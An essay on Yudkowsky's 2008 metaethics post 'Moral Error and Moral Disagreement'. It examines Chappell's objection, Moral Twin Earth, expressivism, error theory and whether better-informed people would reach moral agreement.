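# Yudkowsky's "Moral Error and Moral Disagreement" and whether better-informed people would agree

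## What the 2008 post argues

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published the short essay *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* on the group blog Overcoming Bias on 10 August 2008. Its subject is metaethics, the study of what people mean when they call an act right or wrong and what could make such a statement true. Yudkowsky was responding to the philosopher Richard Chappell, who had objected in the blog's comments that Yudkowsky's theory of morality left no room for moral disagreement. Yudkowsky argues that people can be wrong about what their own morality implies, so two people who mean the same thing by "right" can really disagree about what is right.

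Yudkowsky argues for a much weaker claim in the essay than readers often attribute to him. They take him to be arguing that people would mostly agree on moral questions if they knew more and thought for longer. He did hope for something like this, but he didn't argue for it there.

### "Right" as a fixed function

The essay is part of a series on metaethics that Yudkowsky wrote in the summer of 2008 and that is now on the forum LessWrong. He had set out the core of the theory in late July, in *The Meaning of Right*, which proposes that "right" stands for one enormous function. The function takes a situation and returns a verdict based on whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and a great many other things. People use the function all day, but nobody can inspect it or write it down.

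The function takes a single input, the situation. Yudkowsky contrasts it with a function of two inputs, a situation and a person, which would judge the situation by whatever the person currently cares about. Suppose someone slips Yudkowsky a pill that makes him want to kill people. If "right" took the person as an input, killing would become right for him once the pill took hold. On his account it stays wrong, because "right" already names a particular function and the pill has changed only what drives his behaviour.

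Yudkowsky treats tastes differently from moral judgments. In the comments under *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good*, his follow-up post of 9 August 2008, he used ice cream as an example. If he came to prefer almonds to walnuts, it would be right for him to choose almond praline over rocky road, so his state of mind is part of the justification. His state of mind is not part of the justification for a judgment about killing, although a brain makes the judgment in both cases.

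Yudkowsky also includes in the function the arguments that would sway a person who heard them. A person's present values therefore only approximate the morality they would have after hearing all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". Extrapolation here means working out what someone would judge if they knew more, reasoned better and had heard more arguments. The post also uses the terms "terminal values", for what a person values for its own sake, and "instrumental values", for what they value as a means to something else.

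The philosopher Toby Ord summarized the theory as saying that "I should X" means "I would attempt to X were I fully informed". Yudkowsky wrote *Morality as Fixed Computation* on 8 August because he thought Ord had missed the idea. Ord's wording makes rightness depend on what some version of the speaker would do, whereas Yudkowsky's theory treats rightness as a fixed function that does not depend on this.

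### Chappell's objection

If "right" refers to the function in the speaker's own head, different speakers may be referring to different functions. A commenter called Roko raised this objection under Yudkowsky's 9 August post, writing that the theory had defined about six billion rightnesses, one for each person on the planet. Roko asked how anyone could have a sensible conversation with a man who used "morality" to mean "morality_Eliezer2008".

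Chappell turned the complaint into an argument using an example in which Bob says "Abortion is wrong" and Sally says "No it isn't". Chappell takes it as given that they disagree, and holds that any adequate theory has to account for this. On Yudkowsky's theory, Bob's statement is true exactly when morality_Bob, the set of norms that Bob's word "wrong" refers to, prohibits abortion. Sally can hardly be denying that morality_Bob prohibits abortion, since we may suppose that it does. If she means that morality_Sally permits abortion, she has changed the subject, because Bob was not talking about morality_Sally and both statements can be true. Chappell concluded that whatever Yudkowsky was analysing, "it is not morality".

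Yudkowsky opens his reply by quoting the objection, but he leaves out the step about changing the subject. This makes the reply look slightly lopsided. The first half is about whether Bob can be wrong about morality_Bob, and Sally's side of the problem comes up only afterwards, in an imagined conversation.

### How Bob can be wrong about his own morality

Yudkowsky starts from the premise that two people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and one of them could be wrong about it. Chappell supposes that nobody could dispute what morality_Bob implies about abortion, which Yudkowsky thinks rules out error from the start. "We may not suppose, and there is disputing," he writes, because Bob has no direct access to the output of his own morality.

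Yudkowsky's best guess is that Chappell took morality_Bob for a flat list of the valuations Bob asserts, such as "Abortion is wrong." Yudkowsky means a compact specification that generates Bob's verdicts. He compares it to a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a small table of rules. One such machine, with six states and two symbols, writes 4.640 × 10^1439 ones before it halts. Its table has only twelve entries, and nobody could read that number off it. Since his readers had not understood this idea from the word "computation," Yudkowsky suggests the term "idealized abstract dynamic" instead, meaning a procedure whose outputs its owner may not know.

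One commenter doubted that a person's morality could entail anything if their moral beliefs did not define it, and asked whether a clever enough AI could argue from it to any conclusion. Yudkowsky replied that extrapolation need not mean whatever a superintelligence could talk someone into, and that everybody extrapolates a little. For example, many people would disapprove of the commenter shooting them, though they have never thought about it. A decent rejoinder in the thread was that those people have never considered the question, whereas Bob has considered abortion and reached a verdict. The case for moral error therefore has to rest on particular ways a considered verdict can go wrong, and Yudkowsky gives four.

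Bob may have false beliefs about fetuses, such as that they are aware of the outside world. If he learns that they are not, he may stop opposing abortion, a change in his instrumental values but not in what he ultimately cares about.

Bob may have settled his idea of a person while confused about consciousness. That confusion tempted him to define personhood with phrases like "the beginning of life" or "the human kind", which he would not have used if he had fully understood consciousness. Correcting it changes his stated terminal values, because he will now give different general rules about which things are ends in themselves. Yudkowsky calls these "expressed terminal values", and the word "expressed" matters because the underlying function does not change when Bob describes it better.

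Bob's upbringing also misleads him. He accepts some influences on his thinking as morally valid and rejects others. He grew up Christian and now considers that influence invalid, but it still biases him, without his noticing, when he weighs his values for and against abortion. As a result, he wrongly believes that his present convictions add up to a prohibition. He is mistaken by his own standard, so nobody has to show him that Christianity is false. Yudkowsky notes that he and the economist Robin Hanson seem to differ on how far to trust Bob's own account of his morals in a case like this.

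Last, Bob may be mistaken about what makes things right. He thinks that the word of God determines moral truth and that God forbids abortion in the Bible. This is the most general of the errors, since a bad test of rightness can lead him to accept bad rules on any subject. If accurate knowledge of the universe overturned Bob's metaethics, he would no longer add those rules to his beliefs.

Yudkowsky does not classify the upbringing and religious cases as instrumental or terminal. Correcting for Bob's upbringing changes how the moral considerations add up, which could reverse his verdict on abortion without changing his general principles. Correcting the religious error would remove some of those principles, which counts as a change in stated terminal values by the standard of the personhood case. In all four cases, morality_Bob stays the same.

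Yudkowsky needs only one of these errors to be possible to answer Chappell's "no disputing", and all of them look common. None of this counts against Bob's position on abortion in particular, since Sally's upbringing could have led her into error too.

### What Bob and Sally take themselves to be doing

Yudkowsky says it would be oversimplified to interpret Sally as telling Bob that morality_Bob allows abortion, since people in moral arguments are not reporting on each other's psychology. He instead writes out what the two might say if they were unrealistically sophisticated.

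Bob says that abortion is wrong, and when Sally asks, he says he thinks most humans ought to be persuadable of this. Sally thinks abortion is right, and she believes most humans would come to agree with her if they knew the facts she knows and had heard the same arguments. She doesn't attribute her view to being a psychopath by common human standards. Each therefore believes that they share a moral frame of reference, meaning that "right" means the same, or nearly the same, to both of them. Their intuitions still conflict, and Bob concludes that they have a moral disagreement.

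Sally cautions that neither of them can unfold their own frame or report it by introspection, so they might be wrong to think they mean the same thing. Bob accepts small differences, because if their meanings match "up to the third decimal place", or in the respects that bear on abortion, their moralities should give similar answers on this issue. Sally agrees to treat it as one question until someone proves otherwise. Bob waits for this agreement before saying "Abortion is wrong" without specifying by whose standard, and Sally answers that at least one of them must be mistaken.

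The one exception Bob sees is that their frames might differ on this issue in a way that no fact or argument could resolve. Each could then be right about what their own morality says, and their error would be their shared belief that they are disagreeing.

Yudkowsky argues that Sally doesn't change the subject as long as her moral word and Bob's pick out the same function. Whether they do is a fact about their two brains, which his theory cannot guarantee. He believes that moral disagreement exists, but he considers it an "apparent datum" that still needs explaining, not an irrefutable premise for Chappell to argue from. Chappell replied in the comments that Bob and Sally would disagree even if one of them were impervious to argument.

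### Paperclip maximizers and the psychopath's pill

A paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical AI whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. A pencil maximizer has the same goal for pencils. The two will act differently and may fight over raw materials, but Yudkowsky denies that they disagree about anything. They can share every belief about the world, including which actions produce the most paperclips. A commenter called steven had already suggested this pair to Chappell under Yudkowsky's earlier post, as a clearer example than abortion.

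Yudkowsky argues that if you remove every specific criterion of what one should do, no pure "should" remains for the two machines to dispute. He made the same point to a reader called Jadagul, who had written that a person with some other consistent belief system would think it the best one, just as Jadagul thought of his own. Yudkowsky replied that this person would think the system "frooter" than the others, and would be correct, but that "frooter" does not mean "better".

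The machines illustrate how different two minds must be before they have no common basis for argument. Someone who tells another human being that "we are only different optimization processes" is claiming that the two of them are that different. Yudkowsky calls this an extreme position and recommends against it. His advice is about where the burden of proof lies, and it leaves open the possibility that the description fits someone.

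Yudkowsky extends the presumption even to psychopaths. He argues that a psychopath still shares a common frame with everyone else if, fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that made him a non-psychopath. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill himself if told that his ability to care about others was neurologically damaged. He grants that some psychopaths might not be persuaded by any argument to take it.

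Roko answered, "No, you wouldn't," arguing that Yudkowsky wants the pill only because he cares about other people now, and that he would have no reason to take it if he didn't. Yudkowsky replied that he had said "damaged", not "missing". He was imagining his present self learning that his capacity to care fell short of other humans'. He would want it repaired, even though the repair would change his values, because he values humanity and wants to stay with it.

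That answer works for Yudkowsky, who still has the attachment to humanity that moves him, but it gives no reason to a psychopath who lacks that attachment, which is more or less what Roko had said. Other commenters challenged the appeal to what humans are normally like. Zubon asked whether you would take a pill to care less about others if someone showed you that you cared more than most people do. Another told Yudkowsky that his ability to believe in a personal creator was damaged relative to other humans, and asked if he would like something for it. Presumably he would turn down both pills. If so, closeness to other humans cannot be his whole reason, and he must also be relying on some prior judgment about which human traits are worth having.

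Yudkowsky had been more guarded in July, in *The Meaning of Right*. In that post, three people are dividing a pie, and one of them, a psychopath, insists on having all of it. Yudkowsky wrote that there may be nothing left to do but say that fairness is a third each. Politics and game theory might settle the matter without violence, but that would not be agreement on values.

### What Yudkowsky did and did not claim

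Readers of the 2008 posts tend to run three claims together:

- **People can be mistaken about what their own morality implies.** Yudkowsky argues for this in the August post, and the four sources of error support it.
- **People should presume that other humans share their moral frame until something shows otherwise.** This is in the August post too, as a recommendation.
- **Informed humans would largely agree.** This is a hope from the July post. Yudkowsky saw "much cause to hope for overlap and coherence" among neurologically intact humans, chiefly because of the psychological unity of humankind, the claim that all humans share the same complex mental machinery because they are one sexually reproducing species. Two people in a moral argument, he suggested, are arguing over their approximations to what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. Those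 beliefs might be much closer than their present ones. "Or it might not," he went on.

The fact that people can make moral errors is no reason to think they would agree if those errors were corrected. Bob can be wrong about morality_Bob and Sally about morality_Sally, and correcting both could leave them further apart than before.

Roko nonetheless read the August post as saying that humans disagree about morality only because they lack information. This reading is understandable, since Sally says that most humans would come to agree with her. But she is a character explaining why she thinks she and Bob disagree at all, and Bob thinks the same about the opposite verdict, so her line can't be taken as Yudkowsky's own prediction. Two commenters on Yudkowsky's post of 9 August also made similar claims about abortion. steven said that everyone would probably come to agree about it if they understood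 all the arguments, and Larry D'Anna called it a factual dispute about souls. When Roko complained there that Yudkowsky's theory would not yield a rightness everyone accepts, Yudkowsky answered that his metaethics was "real and objective, just not universal". The LessWrong wiki summary that accompanied a 2012 repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, covers only the question "How can you make errors about morality?"

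Yudkowsky stated his position most plainly in reply to a commenter called Virge, who asked how sure he was that most human moral disagreements come from a lack of information, an inability to work through it, or defects. "I don't claim to be sure at all," Yudkowsky answered. He leaned that way, he explained, because most people take their own era for the wise one and don't expect moral change as large as the change since Archimedes. He added that they confuse disputes over means with disputes over ends, and that they demonize their opponents.

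Virge had offered sexual orientation as a clear example of human minds that differ without anyone being misinformed. Yudkowsky replied that he was speaking only of values people regard as transpersonal, meaning those they would enforce on others, and that his own included no notion of heterosexuality or homosexuality, just as they included no taste for pepperoni pizza. He was not sure whether humans fall into groups with different transpersonal values, but if they do, he expected the groups to differ by age, sex and neurological damage, not religion. He left Roko with the question of how much of the abortion dispute would survive if both sides knew everything that goes on inside a developing fetus and everything about a naturalistic universe.

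Later in the thread, Yudkowsky complained that people were attributing to him views he did not hold. "I do not assert that all humans end up in the same moral frame," he wrote, whatever the method of extrapolation, though he still thought that people typically underestimate how alike human minds are. He said he had designed coherent extrapolated volition, his 2004 proposal that an advanced AI act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on, partly for the case where people do not all want the same thing. Virge accepted the correction and attributed much of the disagreement to having read too much into the essay's last paragraphs.

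## Whether people with different moralities can disagree

Chappell did not think Yudkowsky had dealt with his example. In the comments under *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, he explained that he had stipulated Bob's and Sally's moral commitments for this one case, and had never meant that a person's moral commitments are beyond dispute. Suppose morality_Bob prohibits abortion, morality_Sally allows it, and neither of them has made a mistake in working this out. Chappell thinks Bob and Sally plainly disagree even then, whereas Yudkowsky has to say they only believe they do. Chappell granted that this "datum" might not be irrefutable, but he called denying it "a hefty bullet to bite".

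Chappell also described a Bob who is immune to argument. This Bob's opposition to abortion conflicts with other things he says, but only brain surgery could change his mind. Chappell said that Bob is still mistaken, and doubted that Yudkowsky could agree. If morality_Bob is whatever Bob would believe after hearing various facts and arguments, then a Bob whom no argument can persuade cannot be wrong by that standard.

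Yudkowsky can handle the case of the stubborn Bob fairly well. *Normative extrapolated volition*, a later reference page on his theory, describes an extrapolation that gives a person more information, self-knowledge and self-control. It also takes account of the conditions he would endorse for telling a valid argument from something that merely changes his mind. This extrapolation would remove Bob's stubbornness, as long as it is a fault by some standard of his own. If it isn't, and he would approve of it even with full understanding, he has a different morality from Sally's, as in Chappell's original example.

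### Standards for all reasonable agents

Chappell liked the imagined conversation between Bob and Sally but wanted to go further. He thinks each expects to persuade the other because the concept of morality essentially involves "shared standards common to all fully reasonable agents". People often get these standards wrong, but even two people whose most basic values differ can disagree, since both are trying to describe the same standards. Chappell was not predicting that everyone would come to agree. When he returned to the subject in 2011, he said it was obviously false that all agents would end up with human values. He claimed only that a very different agent could have the concept of what one ought to do and be wrong about what it applies to.

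A commenter, Carl, asked about a superintelligent pencil maximizer that understands human ethics and philosophy better than any human. He argued that if Chappell calls it unreasonable because it doesn't share his moral axioms, he has only moved the problem to the word "reasonable". Chappell would then be applying his own standard, reasonableness_RichardChappell, and Carl thought he would have no better reason to prefer it than that it belongs to him, his culture or his species.

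Chappell answered that he takes "reasonable" as a basic concept, without defining it, and hypothesizes that certain moral norms follow from it, though probably not the ones he happens to hold. He added that Carl's word "superintelligent" was just as normative. A machine could pursue its goals efficiently and update its beliefs flawlessly by the rules of probability, yet start from wild assumptions, such as that the future will be unlike the past. Chappell thinks such a machine is unreasonable, which would mean that good thinking involves more than consistency and efficiency.

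This is a decent point about belief, since most people do think that some starting assumptions are crazy even if the person who holds them is consistent. But a pencil maximizer could predict the world as well as any scientist and still want only pencils, and Chappell's example doesn't show that wanting this is unreasonable. He needs a further premise, that some ultimate ends are unreasonable as well as some beliefs, and he takes this as basic too. So Chappell has to accept an unexplained fact about reasonableness, while Yudkowsky has to deny that Bob and Sally disagree.

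### The 2011 restatement

Chappell put his objection more technically in a 2011 LessWrong discussion. As he reads Yudkowsky, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z" because the speaker, suitably idealized, values X, Y and Z. The speaker's values determine what the word refers to, but a sentence about what is right is not about those values. Chappell considered this an improvement on cruder theories because it explains why a pill that made someone murderous would not make murder right.

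His main complaints were that the theory still rules out disagreement between people whose fundamental values differ, and that it makes everyone infallible in an odd way. Under the theory, a person can know without investigation that their deepest values are right, whatever those turn out to be. Yet people can sensibly wonder whether their deepest values are mistaken.

Other participants relied on Yudkowsky's point that people can be wrong about their own morality, and added that this uncertainty can make a dispute look fundamental when it isn't. Chappell thought this was a difference of degree. Two agents with complete knowledge of what their values imply would not have this uncertainty, but he believed they could still disagree.

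The reply weakens the evidence for Chappell's datum. Everyone's experience of moral argument comes from disputes between people who are unsure of their own values, so intuitions about agents who know their values perfectly may be weak evidence. But the reply doesn't show that those intuitions are false.

Chappell linked the worry about infallibility to the open question argument of the philosopher G. E. Moore. According to that argument, for any natural property, one can agree that an act has it and still ask whether the act is good. *Normative extrapolated volition* answers that goodness and the result of extrapolation could be the same thing without this being obvious, so a person might need a great many arguments to see it. That explains why the question feels open, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the question would stay open even after hearing all the arguments.

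### Moral Twin Earth

The best-known version of Chappell's objection comes from the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who published it in the early 1990s. They were arguing against naturalism, the view that moral words refer to ordinary natural properties. Chappell explained their argument on his blog in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011). Suppose that "right" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's practices of praise and blame, and that on Earth this property is maximizing happiness. Now imagine a planet much like Earth where the property that regulates these practices is obeying Kant's categorical imperative. On the naturalist's theory, the two populations mean different things by "right", so an Earthling who says that maximizing happiness is right and a Twin Earthling who denies it both speak truly and don't actually disagree.

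Most readers are supposed to find this unacceptable. Chappell contrasts it with the older thought experiment about water, in which people on another planet use "water" for a substance that isn't H2O. Few people feel the two planets disagree about water. The moral case seems different because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) explains, the word "right" has much the same social and psychological role on both planets. The inhabitants use it to decide how to act, and it generally moves them to act.

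Horgan and Timmons think they can construct a twin-planet example for any naturalist account of how moral words get their reference. Yudkowsky's theory needs a slightly different example, because on his theory present practice does not settle what "right" refers to. Twins who praise Kantian conduct today may share our morality, with either them or us mistaken about it. The twins therefore have to remain Kantians after learning every fact and hearing every argument, while people on Earth end up with a different view. Yudkowsky must then say that the two planets have no moral disagreement. He already says this about paperclip maximizers, but it is harder to accept about people who deliberate and feel obliged much as we do.

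A naturalist could respond by claiming that all possible agents would converge if suitably idealized. Chappell poses a dilemma for this claim. If idealizing an agent only makes its views informed and coherent, agents will end up with different moral views depending on where they start, since there are surely many coherent ones. If idealizing also means giving the agent the fitting values, the naturalist has already assumed which values are fitting. (Carl had made a similar point to Chappell, but Chappell, who is not a naturalist, feels free to treat the fitting values as basic.) Yudkowsky doesn't need to claim that all agents would converge, since he never expected paperclip maximizers to converge with anyone. The dilemma matters to him only in a weaker form, as a reason to doubt that informed and coherent humans would all agree.

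Yudkowsky's best defence is to question the intuition that people with different moralities disagree. In *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, Dogramaci (2021) reports a firm intuition that he disagrees with his colleagues and his congressman, but no firm intuition that he disagrees with members of radically different communities. He isn't sure that ancient Egyptians and Aztecs disagreed over whether it is "permissible" to cut the heart out of a human sacrifice. If one person says that torture is wrong in one sense, and another denies only that it is wrong in a different sense, he sees no inconsistency between them. Dogramaci thinks this also helps answer a worry people sometimes have, that their moral beliefs are a matter of luck because a different evolutionary history would have given them different ones. If those other creatures would have had different concepts, their judgments would not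 contradict ours and would give us no reason to doubt our own. Yudkowsky gave Jadagul a similar reply about "frooter", though Dogramaci is defending the view that moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks.

Merli, in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), argues that the example leaves out too much detail and loses its intuitive force once the detail is added. Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, have since defended the intuition against another philosopher's attempt to debunk it.

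Another suggestion is that people on the two planets disagree about which property the word "right" should refer to. This helps only if "should" means the same on both planets, and a critic can repeat the argument for that word. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2008, writing that people can't disagree about which algorithm should direct their actions unless they already share a meaning of "should".

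Moral Twin Earth counts against Yudkowsky's view, then, but only as far as we can trust the intuition that we and the twins disagree. It is a version of Chappell's objection, with twins who are much easier to sympathize with than paperclip maximizers.

### Disagreement in attitude

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. Among them, expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes rather than describe facts, so they can say that the twins disagree even without a shared referent. The idea comes from the American philosopher Charles Stevenson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot all be true, and in attitude when their attitudes cannot all be satisfied. Both kinds of disagreement also require at least one of them to want, need or try to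 bring their beliefs or attitudes into line. Stevenson's example is a couple who want to dine together, one at a restaurant with music and the other somewhere quiet. They disagree about where to eat, though neither has to be mistaken about anything.

Stevenson thought moral disputes nearly always involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. A union and a company arguing over wages may differ about how far the cost of living has risen, but they also want different things, and he held that this clash of attitudes makes the dispute ethical. Settling the facts often helps, because beliefs influence attitudes, but it may not be enough. Stevenson concluded in 1944 that some ethical disputes may be impossible to resolve by rational means.

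Stevenson's account rejects Yudkowsky's first prerequisite for disagreement, that the two people be talking about the same thing. On this account, Chappell's Bob and Sally disagree, and so do the inhabitants of the two planets if they ever have to live together. Yudkowsky had already allowed that the paperclip and pencil maximizers disagree if "disagree" covers cases "where two agents have nothing to say to each other". But Stevenson's account covers more than those cases, since the couple choosing a restaurant have plenty to say to each other and may well change each other's minds.

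A better answer is that describing moral disagreement as a clash of attitudes leaves out part of what people think they are doing. Enoch (2008) mentions in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* that some philosophers point out that moral disagreement typically feels like a dispute over an objective matter of fact. Bob and Sally each think the other is mistaken about abortion, unlike the diners, who don't think anyone is mistaken about dinner. If Bob and Sally share a morality, Yudkowsky can take their dispute at face value.

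Yudkowsky could also borrow from Stevenson for disputes between people who don't share a moral frame. Some relativists already treat such disputes as clashes of attitude, and he could do the same while still treating disputes within a shared frame as conflicts of belief. He could then say that Bob and Sally are opposed in every case. This wouldn't satisfy Chappell, who granted in 2011 that Yudkowsky's view allowed for conflicts of attitude but complained that it didn't allow for conflicts of fundamental moral judgment.

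### Error theory and subjectivism

Error theorists are anti-realists who agree with Chappell about what morality would have to be. They hold that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts independent of anyone's attitudes, and fail because there are no such facts. J. L. Mackie, the view's best-known defender, argued in 1977 that moral codes vary because they reflect ways of life. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. To an error theorist, a function that happens to exist in human brains is no substitute for the objective values people had in mind. Chappell recommended error theory in 2011 to anyone who doesn't believe in objective standards.

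In his Princeton doctoral dissertation, *The terrible, horrible, no good, very bad truth about morality*, Joshua Greene (2002) also denies that there are moral truths of the kind realists believe in. He uses psychology and evolutionary theory to explain why there seem to be. He argues that realist moral language promotes misunderstanding and makes conflicts worse, so people would be wise to change how they talk. Yudkowsky instead advises people to presume a shared moral frame and argue on that basis.

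Yudkowsky replies to the error theorist that a word can still apply after people discover they were confused about what it referred to. *Normative extrapolated volition* uses the example of heat. Warmth turned out to be disordered kinetic energy and not a basic ingredient of the universe, but things are still warm. On his account, morality keeps most of its familiar features, since people can be wrong about it and a pill can't change it. He gives up the idea that a valid moral argument must move every possible mind. An error theorist will say that this idea was essential, and that what remains no more deserves the name "morality" than a woman without magical powers deserves the name "witch". Who is right depends on which features ordinary speakers would insist on keeping, and they might not all insist on the same ones.

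Some readers on LessWrong made a related complaint, that the view is subjectivism presented as realism. Simple subjectivism holds that a moral claim reports the speaker's own attitudes. If Jane says that eating meat is wrong and Eric says that it isn't, she is reporting that she disapproves of it and he is reporting that he doesn't, so both can be right. Yudkowsky's theory is not simple subjectivism. One defender compared it to the word "water", whose meaning depends on how English speakers use it, even though sentences about water are not about English speakers.

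The complaint is fairer as an objection to the label "moral realism". *Normative extrapolated volition* claims to preserve moral realism, but it ties "right" to something fixed separately for each person at each moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates realism with the view that moral sentences have the same content whoever utters them. By that measure, Yudkowsky is closer to relativists such as Gilbert Harman. On Harman's view, people who share standards can hold incompatible moral beliefs, but disagreement between people who don't share them has to be explained some other way.

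### Three cases compared

| Case | Yudkowsky | Chappell | Expressivist | Error theorist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and Sally share a morality, and Bob is in error about it | They disagree, and Bob is mistaken | They disagree, and the objective standard decides who is mistaken | They disagree in attitude, and better information may end it | They disagree, but about a property that nothing has |
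| Their moralities differ, and each is right about their own | They don't disagree, though they think they do | They disagree, and at least one is mistaken | They disagree in attitude, and information may not end it | As above |
| Bob is immune to argument | He may be mistaken, if his own standards condemn his stubbornness; otherwise his morality may simply differ | He can be mistaken even if nobody can show him | They disagree in attitude, and argument won't end it | As above; Bob's claim is false whether or not he can see it |

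The philosophers differ most over cases where people's moralities differ, and conceptual argument can't show how common those cases are. Moral Twin Earth, for example, requires only that such a planet be possible. If nearly all human disputes come from error about a shared morality, Yudkowsky gives up very little by denying that the twins disagree. If many come from moralities that really differ, his theory implies that many people who believe they are having a moral argument are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist in ideal circumstances, and treats the amount of radical disagreement as essentially an empirical question. Bob and Sally can't answer it by introspection, because their argument would feel the same to them whether or not they shared a morality.

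## Whether better-informed people would agree

Yudkowsky expected a good deal of agreement mainly for a biological reason, the psychological unity of humankind. He appealed to it in the 2008 posts without setting out the argument, so Larry D'Anna set it out in a comment on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*.

### The evolutionary argument

The argument concerns complex adaptations, traits such as the eye that work only when many genes are present together. Suppose that a new moral faculty needed eight genes, each carried by one person in ten. If people inherit the genes independently, only one person in 100 million would have all eight. That person's children would probably lose the set, because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so natural selection could hardly favour the faculty.

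A complex adaptation therefore has to build up roughly one gene at a time. A gene that is useful by itself spreads until nearly everyone carries it. A second gene that helps only in the presence of the first can then spread too, and so on. By the time the adaptation is complex, the whole species has it. People still differ by scattered single changes, which D'Anna compared to differences in height or skin colour. The main exception is sex, since each sex can have complex adaptations that the other lacks.

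On this view everyone has the machinery for empathy, though it influences some people more than others. D'Anna thought that people with no empathy have a broken copy of this machinery, much as albinos have broken genes for pigment. He agreed that the question needed data, but thought the theoretical argument was strong.

I think most of this is right as biology. The argument makes it very unlikely that some humans have an entire moral faculty that others lack, or that some are natural paperclip maximizers. But people with the same moral faculties may still reach different verdicts.

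Virge, the commenter who had raised sexual orientation, pressed this point. A single set of human genes has to be able to build either a male or a female, and the switch between them is not perfectly binary, so people vary widely in whom they are attracted to. Virge granted that sexual preference should therefore vary more than most traits. But if shared genes allow that much variation in one part of psychology, other parts might also vary widely even though they look uniform. Virge mentioned how readily people override their empathy when an authority tells them to.

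D'Anna and Virge were closer than they sounded, because both allowed differences of degree. Such differences can be enough to cause a moral disagreement. Suppose two people care about both loyalty and fairness, but one gives loyalty slightly more weight. They will agree about most things, but when the two considerations are nearly balanced they may disagree, even if neither is wrong about any fact.

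### Questions our ancestors never faced

Roko objected that evolution gave people a set of "yuck" and "yum" reactions to situations their ancestors often met. He thought abortion probably wasn't one of those situations, so people have to compare it to one that was. They will approve of abortion if they see it as helping a fellow member of the tribe, but not if they see it as infanticide. Roko argued that the shared reactions don't determine which comparison is right.

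Yudkowsky asked why fully informed people with the same reactions would direct them at different things. He also noted that quite a few hunter-gatherer tribes practise infanticide as a form of birth control, so the reaction may be less fixed than Roko assumed. His question is fair, but he assumes that information settles which comparison to use, when two people could know everything about a fetus and still find different resemblances important.

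Another commenter imagined a "something maximizer", a machine that makes as many copies as it can of whatever object it is first given. A machine given a paperclip and an identical machine given a pencil will have different goals for good. The commenter suspected that human morality also has blank spaces that experience fills in, perhaps permanently. He thought that people mostly share a list of values but rank them differently, and that whether it is better to die with honour or live in disgrace depends on where you grew up.

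This is a more serious problem for the evolutionary argument than genetic variation, because it would arise even if everyone were born exactly alike. One commenter in the thread replied that cultural differences would disappear once people learned about the other cultures they could have grown up in. But someone who already has values will use them to judge those other cultures. As another commenter pointed out, "if I had grown up in a different culture" means "if the baby that grew into me had", and that baby might have become someone else in every way that matters here.

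### When the order of arguments decides the verdict

Even one person may not have a single informed view. In the comments under *The Meaning of Right*, Marcello worried about "nasty butterfly effects" in extrapolation. The order you heard the arguments in, your mood at the time, or whether you had just had coffee could influence which arguments you came to trust. This is path dependence, where the result of reflection depends on the route taken. Marcello asked what to do if a person who considered every argument could settle into more than one stable view, or never settle at all.

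Here is a simple case. Nora is deciding whether a surgeon may kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. She will hear two arguments:

- **Trust principles.** Gut reactions to particular cases are leftovers from evolution and upbringing, so we should go by general principles, such as saving the most lives.
- **Trust cases.** General principles only summarize our judgments about particular cases, so a principle that clashes with a firm judgment about a case must be wrong.

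Suppose Nora scores arguments out of 100 and accepts any that scores above 50. "Trust principles" and "trust cases" each score 60 if she hears that argument first, but 30 if she has already accepted the other. If she hears "trust principles" first, she accepts it and concludes that the surgeon may kill. When she then hears "trust cases", her horror at the killing seems to be the kind of gut reaction she has learned to ignore, so the argument scores 30 and she rejects it. If she hears "trust cases" first, she accepts it, and her horror counts as evidence against the principle. "Trust principles" then scores 30, and she concludes that the surgeon may not kill.

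Nora has the same brain, the same facts and the same two arguments in both cases. The order in which she hears the arguments matters because accepting one changes how she assesses the next, and a lot of moral philosophy consists of arguments about which other arguments to trust. If every argument had a fixed weight, order would make no difference. Hearing the arguments again won't help, since each view gives her reasons to reject the other.

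Wei Dai, another commenter, thought plenty of evidence showed that people's moral views do depend on the order of arguments. He asked what fraction of all possible computations give the same answer regardless of the order of their inputs, and why anyone should expect human morality to be among them. When Yudkowsky asked if he meant that people's final views would not cluster at all, Wei Dai said that was possible, but that they might also cluster somewhere horrifying, such as voluntary human extinction. He saw no reason to trust where human minds would end up, because evolution never prepared them to hear every possible argument.

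About a decade later, someone replied that a random end point could still be good. He imagined a thousand copies of a thoughtful person living together comfortably and debating what to do with the universe until a large majority agreed on a plan. Slightly different versions of this process might produce different plans, but he would consider a random one of them a pretty good outcome, and certainly better than a universe full of paperclips. He had no answer for what happens if the copies never stop deliberating.

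That seems right, since someone choosing a future may be content with any of several good ones. But it only makes disagreement less worrying, without giving us a reason to expect agreement. It also leaves a gap in Yudkowsky's theory. If hearing the arguments in some orders would lead Bob to condemn abortion and hearing them in others would lead him to accept it, morality_Bob may have no answer on abortion for Bob to be wrong about.

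### Choosing how to idealize people

Extrapolation also needs a method, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that anything privileges one method over the rest. He describes human minds as messy collections of conflicting parts. A person can resolve these conflicts in many ways, and if there are no independent moral facts, only coherence and the person's starting point guide the process. In explaining why an AI's values might go astray, Yudkowsky has said that reality corrects false beliefs but does not correct goals in the same way. Carlsmith asks which part of this explanation doesn't apply to humans.

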